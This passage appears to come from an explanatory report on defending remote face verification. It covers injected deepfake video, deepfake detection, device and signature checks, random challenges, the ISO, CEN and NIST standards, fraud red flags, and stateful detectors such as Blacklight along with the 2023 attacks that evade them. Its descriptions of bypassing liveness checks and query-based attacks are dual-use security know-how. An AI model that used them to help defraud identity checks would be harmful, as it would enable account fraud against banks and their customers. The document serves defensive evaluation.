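PAD detectors mostly look for traces of the object in front of the lens. When an attacker plays a video on a screen in front of the camera, the camera also records signs of the screen, such as the moiré and hard reflections described earlier. An injected video bypasses the camera, so it contains no traces of paper, glass or silicone, and a detector that learned to recognise those materials may well pass it.

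The clearest case is a recording of the customer's own earlier session. It shows a live face in front of a real camera, so a PAD system that passes it has classified the video correctly. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of a planned international standard, distinguishes such unmodified recordings from modified ones, such as face swaps, and from fully synthetic faces.

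Good presentation attack detection may encourage injection. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, explains that the best liveness detectors easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat, because an attacker who has found a way to inject video can reuse it without having to put on a mask for each attempt.

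Presentation attack detection (PAD) still makes injection harder. SP 800-63A-4, the identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), notes that an injected video must also pass the liveness check, and a crude deepfake may look unnatural enough to fail. But NIST does not consider PAD sufficient against all such attacks.

The matcher may provide no protection when somebody opens a new account. At login, the attacker's video has to resemble a customer whose face is already on file. But an applicant supplies both the document and the video, so a fraudster with a forged document can put the same synthetic face on both and get a high similarity score. Only the document check and the detector can then stop the fraud, and NIST's limit allows an automated document check to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents.

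### Examining the image

Face-swapping software has to blend a new face into every frame, which may leave a blur around the mouth or eyes, lighting that doesn't fit the room, or lips out of sync with the speech. A deepfake detector is usually a neural network that has learned to recognise these traces from labelled genuine and synthetic videos, as most PAD systems learn to recognise the traces of prints and masks.

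This approach depends on the attacker's software leaving traces similar to those in the training data. New software may leave different traces, and a replayed genuine recording has none. An adaptive attacker can also add a perturbation that makes the detector less likely to flag the video, which is easier when the video is injected than when it passes through a camera.

According to ISO's draft, trace detection works best on deepfakes made live, which usually have many defects. An attacker who prepares a video in advance has time to find and repair its defects.

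The training data may also contain the wrong kind of deepfake. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports that Stephanie Schuckers, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, found that most deepfakes in benchmark training datasets did not match the person they were supposed to imitate. Her laboratory has therefore been testing face-swapping apps. One app produced a video in which every frame matched the target. Another app's video looked convincing at a glance but failed to follow the subject's movements, and none of its frames matched.

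A detector's overall score on such a dataset can be misleading, because a matcher would refuse most of the fakes anyway. Suppose a test contains 1,000 deepfakes, of which 200 match their targets, and the detector misses 50, giving it an APCER of 5%. The detector may have missed anywhere from 0% to 25% of the fakes that could succeed, depending on how many of the 50 are among the 200 that match.

### Verifying the device and the path from the camera

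A provider can also check where the video came from, regardless of what it shows. ISO's draft divides injection methods into two groups. In one, the attacker installs a fake camera that the system treats as real. In the other, a real camera works normally and the attacker replaces its data on the way to the matcher. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, told the FIDO conference that the replacement can happen in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or between the app and the remote server. He said vendors disagree about which parts of this path they are responsible for.

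The provider's app can check for a virtual camera (a program that passes off stored or generated video as a live feed), for an emulator (a program that imitates a phone), or for signs that someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions. These checks rely on the app getting accurate information about the device. An attacker who owns the device can try to falsify that information or alter the app itself. According to ISO's draft, this takes more skill on a phone than on a computer. A web page can usually inspect less of the device than an installed app can.

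Cryptography provides stronger evidence. Suppose the server sends a fresh random number n, and the device uses a secret key k to sign the video v together with n:

σ = Sign_k(v, n).

The server then verifies the signature σ with the matching public key. If anyone changes v after the device signs it, the verification fails. An old recording also fails because its signature covers a different n. But the signature protects v only after the device signs it, so if an attacker replaces v before that, the fake gets a valid signature.

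NIST requires encrypted and authenticated channels throughout the check. These keep outsiders from changing the video in transit, but they don't stop a fraudulent applicant, who is the sender, from injecting fake video before it is encrypted.

The safest place to sign video is inside the camera. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) consider this technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, since many consumer cameras remain unprotected. If camera signing did become common, an attacker who could not extract the key could still point the signing camera at a screen. That would be a presentation attack, which PAD handles much better than injected video, so camera signatures would also make PAD more useful.

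Some people in the industry would rather stop using video as evidence. In Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez of the identity company Verifyo argues for credentials signed by a trusted issuer, so that a service checks a signature instead of a face. He has a commercial interest, but the argument is sound for forged documents and faces. The service must still establish that the person presenting the credential is its owner, and a face check is a common way to do that.

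### Challenges that nobody can prepare for

A random challenge can stop a replayed recording even when the recording is flawless. The server chooses an instruction at the last moment, such as "turn left, then smile", and checks that the video shows the right response. If it chooses equally among N possible sequences, and an attacker has prepared a video for k of them, the prepared attack meets the challenge with probability

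k/N.

If the system can ask only for "left then right" or "right then left", a single prepared video works half the time. Five different actions in random order give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 sequences, so one video works less than 1% of the time. ISO's draft gives more than a hundred possible orders as an example of enough variety to prevent prepared attacks. The server should both choose the sequence and analyze the response, and the instructions should be encrypted in transit, or an attacker could read or alter the challenge.

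Some challenges go to the camera instead of the person. The server might tell the camera to change focus in a particular pattern and check that the face blurs and sharpens to match. On a phone, it can also compare the movement in the video with readings from the motion sensor. An attacker would have to reproduce these effects in the injected data.

Schuckers described a challenge in which the phone's screen shows a random series of shapes and the system checks for the same series in the reflection on the applicant's eyes. With four possible shapes and a series of five, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. A deepfake would have to add each shape to the eyes as it appears on the screen. Schuckers said that this makes the attack considerably harder and that the challenge is one of many methods that seem effective, but Biometric Update's account of her talk gives no error rates.

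The reflection is also very small. The front of the eye acts as a curved mirror with a radius of about 8 millimetres. If a screen 7 centimetres wide is held 30 centimetres away, its reflection is about 0.9 millimetres wide. If a face 15 centimetres wide fills 720 pixels, the reflected screen is only four or five pixels wide. Glasses, a bright window or a cheap front camera could easily hide the shapes, so many genuine users may fail this challenge.

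Random challenges stop prepared videos, but their protection against live face swaps depends on what the attacker's software can render in real time. If it can render an acceptable response to any challenge, making the challenges less predictable doesn't help. Designers therefore look for actions that live face swaps handle badly, such as moving a hand in front of the face. NIST requires random cues in video interviews and gives the example of moving an object between the camera and the face. Developers of deepfake software can train it on the same actions, so a challenge that works now may stop working.

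The three approaches work better together. Image analysis cannot detect a flawless old recording, but a random challenge stops it. The challenge also pushes attackers towards live deepfakes, whose defects image analysis is best at finding. Device checks limit which tools attackers can use to create and insert those deepfakes.

### What the standards test

iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* is the catalogue entry for CEN/TS 18099, which the European standards body CEN published in November 2024. The specification covers the replacement of captured data before the system extracts features from it. It leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107 and also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, such as the protected chips that store keys. A laboratory that follows it therefore does not test the part of a product on which the strongest path protection depends.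 CEN approved the specification for provisional use, initially for three years.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on it. ISO's public listing for the project, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, describes it as a working draft whose comment period has closed, and the EAB was still discussing a minimum list of attack methods in 2026. The figures below come from the April 2025 draft. They may change, and they may differ from CEN's.

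The draft has three levels of evaluation. At the lowest level, a developer can assess its own product or a laboratory can spend two or three days on it. At the middle level, called substantial, the laboratory tries at least 10 kinds of fake and two injection methods over 25 person-days. The high level requires at least 15 kinds of fake, three injection methods and 30 person-days. At both upper levels, the laboratory must include attacks that the product's security documentation does not list.

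A test of this kind is a search for weaknesses and does not produce an APCER. If an attack works once and the laboratory can repeat it, the product has a vulnerability, however often the same attack fails. The laboratory then rates the attack by adding points for the effort needed to develop it and to repeat it. Here are two invented attacks, scored with the draft's points:

| Effort | First attack | Second attack |
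|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 16 |
| Expertise | 7 | 11 |
| Inside knowledge of the product | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 41 |
| Rating | Basic | High |

In the first attack, one expert spends up to 25 days on development. A moderately skilled person can then repeat the attack within a day using public information and ordinary equipment. The second attack takes more than 25 days and requires several kinds of expert, sensitive information about the product, and custom-built equipment. The other criteria, such as access to pictures of the victim and human supervision, add no points for either attack.

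A product fails if a successful attack is rated at or below the level of the evaluation. At the substantial level, a laboratory would fail a product because of the first attack. The second attack also worked, but its rating is above that level, so the laboratory would record it as a residual risk instead of failing the product.

This approach simulates an adaptive attacker better than a fixed set of fakes does, because the laboratory can study the product and change its methods. But it doesn't cover attackers who have more time than the laboratory. A criminal group that expects to open thousands of accounts could find it worthwhile to spend well over 25 days.

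The draft is quite lenient about false rejections of genuine users. It requires the laboratory to record at least 300 genuine attempts and recommends a false rejection limit of 15%. At the earlier rate of 100 attacks per million attempts, a detector that caught every attack but flagged 15% of genuine users would raise about 1,500 false alarms for each attack. Even if a detector rejected none of the 300 genuine attempts, the test could not rule out a false rejection rate of 1%.

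NIST's rules apply to organisations that verify identities for US federal services, and other organisations can adopt them. They set numerical limits for most parts of the check, but not for the detection of injected or forged media:

| Part of the check | NIST's limit |
|---|---|
| Matcher accepts a stranger | 1 in 10,000 |
| Matcher rejects the right person | 1 in 100 |
| System accepts an impostor's presentation attack | Under 7% |
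| Document check accepts a fraudulent document | 10% |
| Document check rejects a genuine document | 10% |
| Injected or forged media | No numerical limit |

To counter injected media, NIST requires providers to use technical controls that increase confidence that the camera is genuine, such as detecting virtual cameras and emulators. Providers must also analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery and test automated analysis on both genuine media and available fakes. NIST recommends, but does not require, authenticating the camera or device.

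A provider must tell the services that rely on it, on request, which fakes it tested against and how many the analysis missed. It must also measure false alarms, but the disclosure rule for this analysis does not mention them, so a bank that relies on the provider should ask for that figure separately.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies authentication products, has its own requirements for face verification. Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, writes in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that these requirements address injection but do not require an independent laboratory to test products with injection attacks. According to Biometric Update, version 5.0 of the requirements moves closer to NIST's, with more test subjects at Level 2 and stricter limits on false acceptances and false rejections. These changes make the measured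 matching errors more reliable but do not add a test of injection.

The European standard ETSI 119 461 already requires testing and documented evidence of injection attack detection, according to the EAB experts. ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* describes another planned standard, which would make tests of deepfake detectors comparable and repeatable. It would help buyers compare how well detectors examine the image, while ISO/IEC 25456 covers injection more broadly.

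### Laboratory results and real fraud

The results published under these standards look excellent. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia's injection attack detection stopped every attack the laboratory tried. iProov (2025), another supplier of face verification, writes that no injection method succeeded in tests of its own product.

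A buyer cannot interpret a result of "no attack succeeded" without knowing how many attacks the laboratory tried, what access it had to the product and how many days it spent. Under the ISO draft, that result could follow a self-assessment, two or three days of work, or more than 30 days. The draft also lets the developer decide whether to publish the laboratory's report, so failures may stay private, and the public record is likely to make products look better than they are.

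iProov's wording raises a further question. If the laboratory cannot get any injection method to work in the allotted time, the ISO draft allows it to skip the fakes altogether. If iProov's test followed a similar rule, the result is evidence that the path was hard to break into, and says nothing about whether the system would have recognised a deepfake that got through.

Independent government tests have found much more variation between products, at least for presentation attacks. In the DHS Remote Identity Validation Rally, only one of twelve passive systems met the limit for missed attacks. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department is extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. The results will depend greatly on how the testers deliver the deepfakes. Showing a deepfake on a screen tests PAD again, while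 injecting it also tests the video's path into the system. Deepfakes from real fraud attempts would be more informative than ones made in a laboratory because they would show what criminals use.

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, analysed reports from financial institutions and found that criminals had opened accounts with fraudulent identities that the institutions suspected were AI-generated. They used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. Institutions often detected the synthetic documents only when they reviewed a customer's file after the customer had passed the original check. FinCEN's alert does not give a success rate or separate injected videos from forged documents, so it cannot show how often any particular detector failed.

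FinCEN also cites a February 2024 CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of a chief financial officer. The deepfake fooled a person rather than an automated identity check, so the case is not evidence about the detectors above, but it does show that a human reviewer is not a dependable backup for them.

### Device and session signals

Information outside the video can reveal an attack even when the face looks genuine. FinCEN's red flags include a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, device or location data that conflicts with the identity documents, and a customer who asks to switch to another means of communication after repeated technical problems. Others concern the account, such as a new account with rapid transactions or large payments to gambling sites.

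Some of these signals measure how far a session departs from what the provider would expect of that customer, as anomaly detection does. Others, such as the webcam plugin, come from known frauds and are closer to a list of attack traces. FinCEN warns that a single red flag is not necessarily evidence of illicit activity, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a service receives a million applications, of which 100 are injection attacks. Webcam software appears in 60 of the attacks and in 0.5% of genuine applications, or about 5,000. The software is 120 times as common in attacks as in genuine applications, but if the service flags every application that uses it, only 60 of the 5,060 flagged applications, or 1.2%, are attacks.

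A second signal could be a location that conflicts with the documents. If it appears in 40% of attacks and 2% of genuine applications, and is independent of the first signal, then 24 attacks and 100 genuine applications have both signals, so 19% of the doubly flagged applications are attacks. Reviewing these 124 applications is manageable, but a rule that requires both signals would miss 76 of the 100 attacks.

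The signals may also be correlated among genuine applicants. Someone who works abroad may use webcam software for meetings and connect through a VPN that makes them appear to be in another country. If 10% of genuine applicants with webcam software also have a conflicting location, 500 of them have both signals, and the share of attacks among all applicants with both falls from 19% to under 5%. A provider that multiplies the separate rates would greatly overstate the risk from these applicants.

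An adaptive attacker can try to make the session look ordinary by using an unmodified phone in the right country. Some signals take longer to fake. NIST recommends checking how long a phone subscription or email account has existed and whether the phone number has recently moved to a new device. An attacker can pass an account-age check by taking over an old account, but that takes more work than opening a new one.

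Many innocent users have unusual devices. People install virtual cameras to blur their background or improve a poor picture, and some remove a phone's restrictions to keep using it after the manufacturer stops updating it. An old phone or a slow connection can cause the repeated technical problems on FinCEN's list. Haider advises buyers to ask how false rejections vary by device and to be suspicious of a vendor that claims no limits with older phones or certain browsers.

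NIST requires providers to test their biometric technology in realistic conditions, including on the devices they expect users to have. It also requires that the matcher perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than it does overall. For example, if the matcher rejects 0.6% of all genuine users, it may reject at most 0.75% of those of any sex, age group or skin tone. NIST sets no such limit for owners of a particular type of phone, although people with less money are more likely to have old phones.

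How much a flag harms these users depends on what the service does next. Haider suggests a new capture on another device, a call to a phone number that the provider has verified separately, or a visit to a branch. A service can also open the account with low limits and require another check before the first large transfer. These measures let the service act on weak evidence without refusing every honest applicant it flags. But an applicant with one old phone and no nearby branch may be unable to complete any of the extra checks.

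NIST requires providers to have a procedure for challenging a failed fraud check, and to make it easy to find and use. It also recommends, but does not require, offering applicants who fail an unattended check the help of a trusted referee, a trained person who can consider their circumstances. The referee must receive a summary of the failed checks.

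## Watching the sequence of attempts

An attacker without a copy of the matcher often has to submit many slightly different inputs and learn from the replies, so a detector can look for the series instead of judging each input alone. Detectors of this kind protect image classifiers. The best one stopped every ordinary attack in its developers' tests, but in 2023, attacks adapted to such detectors succeeded almost every time. Login systems can also take the simpler step of limiting how often a user may fail.

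### Why an attack leaves a trail

An attacker without the model's internals has to estimate gradients from its scores. If u is a random direction and h is small,

(s(x + hu) − s(x)) / h

shows how fast the score rises in that direction. A small colour picture has 3,072 values, so the attacker has to average over many directions, take a short step, and start again. If the service returns only a decision, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the desired decision and move it gradually towards the intended picture, checking that the decision stays the same. Both methods produce long runs of nearly identical queries.

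Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that remembers each account's queries. It works as follows:

1. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns each query into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from that account with the closest lists and averages the 50 distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query, and the service closes the account.

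The encoder learns from pairs of pictures. If e and e₊ are its outputs for a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy, and e′ and e₋ are its outputs for two different pictures, training minimises

‖e − e₊‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e′ − e₋‖²).

The first term pulls copies together, and the second pushes different pictures at least m apart. Comparing pixels directly would be easier to evade, because a slight rotation changes most pixels but not what the picture shows.

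Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, then ran two standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. One attack needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, and the other needed 14,720 and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one detection every 51 queries, which is about as early as a detector that compares 50 neighbours can flag an attack.

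Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker needed a new account after each detection. An adaptive attacker who disguised each query with a specially trained network needed about 97 accounts and succeeded 76% of the time. If the detector had used pixel distances instead of the encoder, 12 accounts would have been enough.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, object that banned attackers can easily open new accounts. In their example, an attacker who did so after each ban got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Blacklight therefore compares each query with those from all accounts, and refuses a flagged query instead of banning the sender. The 2019 detector would be far too slow for this, because checking one query against a million stored ones would take about 240 times as long as running the classifier.

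Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of *Blacklight*, give these steps and settings for CIFAR-10:

1. Round every colour value coarsely, so that 110 and 115, for example, both become 100.
2. Write the 3,072 values in a row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 runs.
3. Combine each run with a secret random value and apply a one-way hash. This produces a number that changes completely if anything in the run changes.
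4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored one.

Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it removes 50 × 20/3,053 ≈ 0.3 of the 50 numbers. If a share q of the runs changes, about 50(1 − q) numbers remain. The threshold of 25 therefore flags pictures that have roughly half their runs in common. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't predict which runs will end up in the fingerprint.

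The 2022 version reports tests against eight attacks. Blacklight detected seven of them after an average of two to nine queries and the eighth, the Boundary attack, after fewer than 50. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except Boundary, and because the service refused those queries, no attack succeeded. The 2020 version compares Blacklight with the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10, against attackers who carry on after each detection:

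| Attack | Median queries needed | Queries before Blacklight detects it | Queries Blacklight flags | Success against 2019 detector | Success against Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 1,961 | 2 | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 6,447 | 2 | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary, labels only | 2,076 | 28 | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO, using scores | 760 | 2 | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
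| HopSkipJump, labels only | 957 | 6 | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of genuine pictures. It has to empty its store from time to time, so after each refusal an attacker could wait until that happens before trying again. If the store were emptied daily, the fastest of the five attacks would take about three years this way.

### The 2023 attack on stateful detectors

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted the query patterns of six known attacks to evade such detectors. They tested the adapted attacks on four detectors: the 2019 detector, Blacklight, PIHA (another image detector) and IIoT-SDA (which protects a malware classifier). Existing attacks had almost never succeeded against the strongest of these. The best of the adapted attacks succeeded almost every time against all four, on several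 datasets and with a practical number of queries. The detectors ran unmodified, and the attacker did not need to know which one was in use.

The weakness is that a refusal reveals something about which queries the detector treats as similar, and Blacklight's secret value doesn't hide that. The developers of both earlier detectors had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Feng and colleagues also attacked several modified versions of the detectors and remained highly successful.

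A stricter detector, which counts more distant queries as similar, catches attackers who spread their queries out but also flags more genuine users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors and relate them to false alarms. Before this paper, developers had mostly chosen the encoder and threshold by trial and error.

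Another approach adds random noise to each input before the model sees it, which makes the replies less useful for estimating gradients. *Closing the Gap*, also from 2023, notes that such noise can hinder attackers who rely on queries but mostly fails against those with access to the model's internals. The noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### From image services to logins

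Chen and colleagues tested the 2019 encoder only on CIFAR-10, where two random pictures rarely look alike. But a customer who logs in every morning submits the same face from the same phone. The encoder is designed to ignore small shifts and changes of brightness, so it might well flag many of these logins.

Blacklight would probably have the opposite problem with a real camera. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, about 4.5% of the values would differ after rounding between two pictures of a still face. A run of 20 values would stay the same with probability 0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.40, so only about 20 of the 50 numbers would match, and any movement would reduce this further. With its current settings, Blacklight would therefore rarely flag genuine logins, but it could also miss a series of fakes held up to a camera. The method suits injected files better, because they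 reach the system exactly as the attacker computed them.

The replies also help an impostor much less. The three label-only attacks in the table begin with an input that already gets the desired label. In a login, that would be an input the system already accepts as the victim, which is what the impostor is trying to find. Refusals alone reveal little. If an attempt has a 1% chance of acceptance, the reply carries only 0.08 bits of information on average.

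A login system can also limit the number of attempts. Even the fastest attack in the table needed a median of 760 queries, so stopping after ten failures should defeat these attacks without any test of similarity, as long as the attacker cannot get around the limit. Blacklight becomes less reliable on very short attacks. When Li and colleagues thinned their recorded attacks to ten queries each, it detected between 31% and 100% of them, depending on the method.

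### NIST's limits on failed attempts

SP 800-63B-4 (2025), the authentication volume of NIST's guidelines, sets such limits for US federal services. They are looser for systems with PAD that meets its requirements:

| Consecutive failures | Without PAD | With PAD |
|---|---|---|
| Before delays begin | 5 | 10 |
| Before the system disables biometric login | 50 | 100 |

Once delays begin, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. BIO iTC, a technical group that commented on the first draft, objected that a fixed 30-second delay would rule out other solutions already in use. The final version makes 30 seconds a minimum and lets agencies set stricter limits. The online edition of NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* still had the same figures in August 2026. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*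 reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has published assessment criteria for this volume.

NIST requires presentation attack detection (PAD) for faces and recommends it for fingerprints and irises. It also recommends that tests show the system accepting fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. It bans voice matching for authentication.

The limits work well against strangers who present their own faces. At the maximum false match rate of 1 in 10,000, even 100 attempts would give a stranger only about a 1% chance of getting in. The limits are much less effective against good fakes. If a system accepts 7% of fakes and the attempts are independent, the repeated-attempt formula from the voice section gives a 52% chance of success within ten attempts and over 99% within 100. The delays add little protection, because the last 90 attempts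 would take only 45 minutes of waiting.

NIST therefore allows a service to use biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as the user's phone, so an impostor with a perfect mask still has to steal the phone. NIST also recommends matching on the user's own device, because an attack on a central matcher could affect more people.

### What the limits leave open

An attack prepared on a substitute model may need only one attempt at the target, which leaves no series to detect. In Chen and colleagues' tests, such attacks made an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier mislabel up to 73.8% of images, but the one attack aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded only 18.8% of the time. Impersonation is closer to that targeted attack, since the attacker has to match a particular person. The tests favoured the attacker somewhat, because the substitute was trained on the same data as the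 target.

Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a classifier trained on perturbed images from several other models. The combination reduced the 18.8% to 1.0%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. For faces, an attacker can download a substitute model. In the 2025 face competition described earlier, perturbations computed on a public model got past even the most robust matcher up to 20% of the time.

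Limits on each account also miss an attacker who tries each of many accounts once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, one attempt on each of 100 accounts has a 63% chance of opening at least one, and no account records more than one failure. A shared store like Blacklight's might detect the same file sent to many accounts, but an attacker who imitates 100 people would send 100 different faces. Requiring each user's phone is a much stronger protection against this attack. Without that requirement, a service has to look for other links between the attempts, such as the device and session signals in the previous section.

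An attacker can also spread attempts over time. NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures once the user logs in successfully, so an attacker who makes only a few failed attempts between the user's logins never reaches the limit. Counting failures for longer would catch more slow attacks but would also lock out more genuine users.

Some genuine users will reach the limit anyway. NIST recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. At a 5% rate, if failures were independent, a user would fail five times in a row about once in 3.2 million sets of five attempts. But the cause of one failure, such as poor light or an old phone, usually remains at the next attempt. One of the face detectors described at the start flagged 66% of users in low light on one phone. Under those conditions, about 13% of users would fail five times in a row if each attempt had an independent 66% chance of failure, and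 66% would if the detector flagged the same people every time.

Somebody could also lock the real user out by deliberately failing to log in. To make this harder, NIST allows services to require a test that blocks automated attempts, to gradually lengthen the delay between attempts from 30 seconds to an hour, or to consider whether the location and timing are normal for that user. It also requires every service to offer a way to log in without biometrics. This helps people the matcher or detector keeps rejecting, but an attacker can choose it too, so it has to be just as hard to break.
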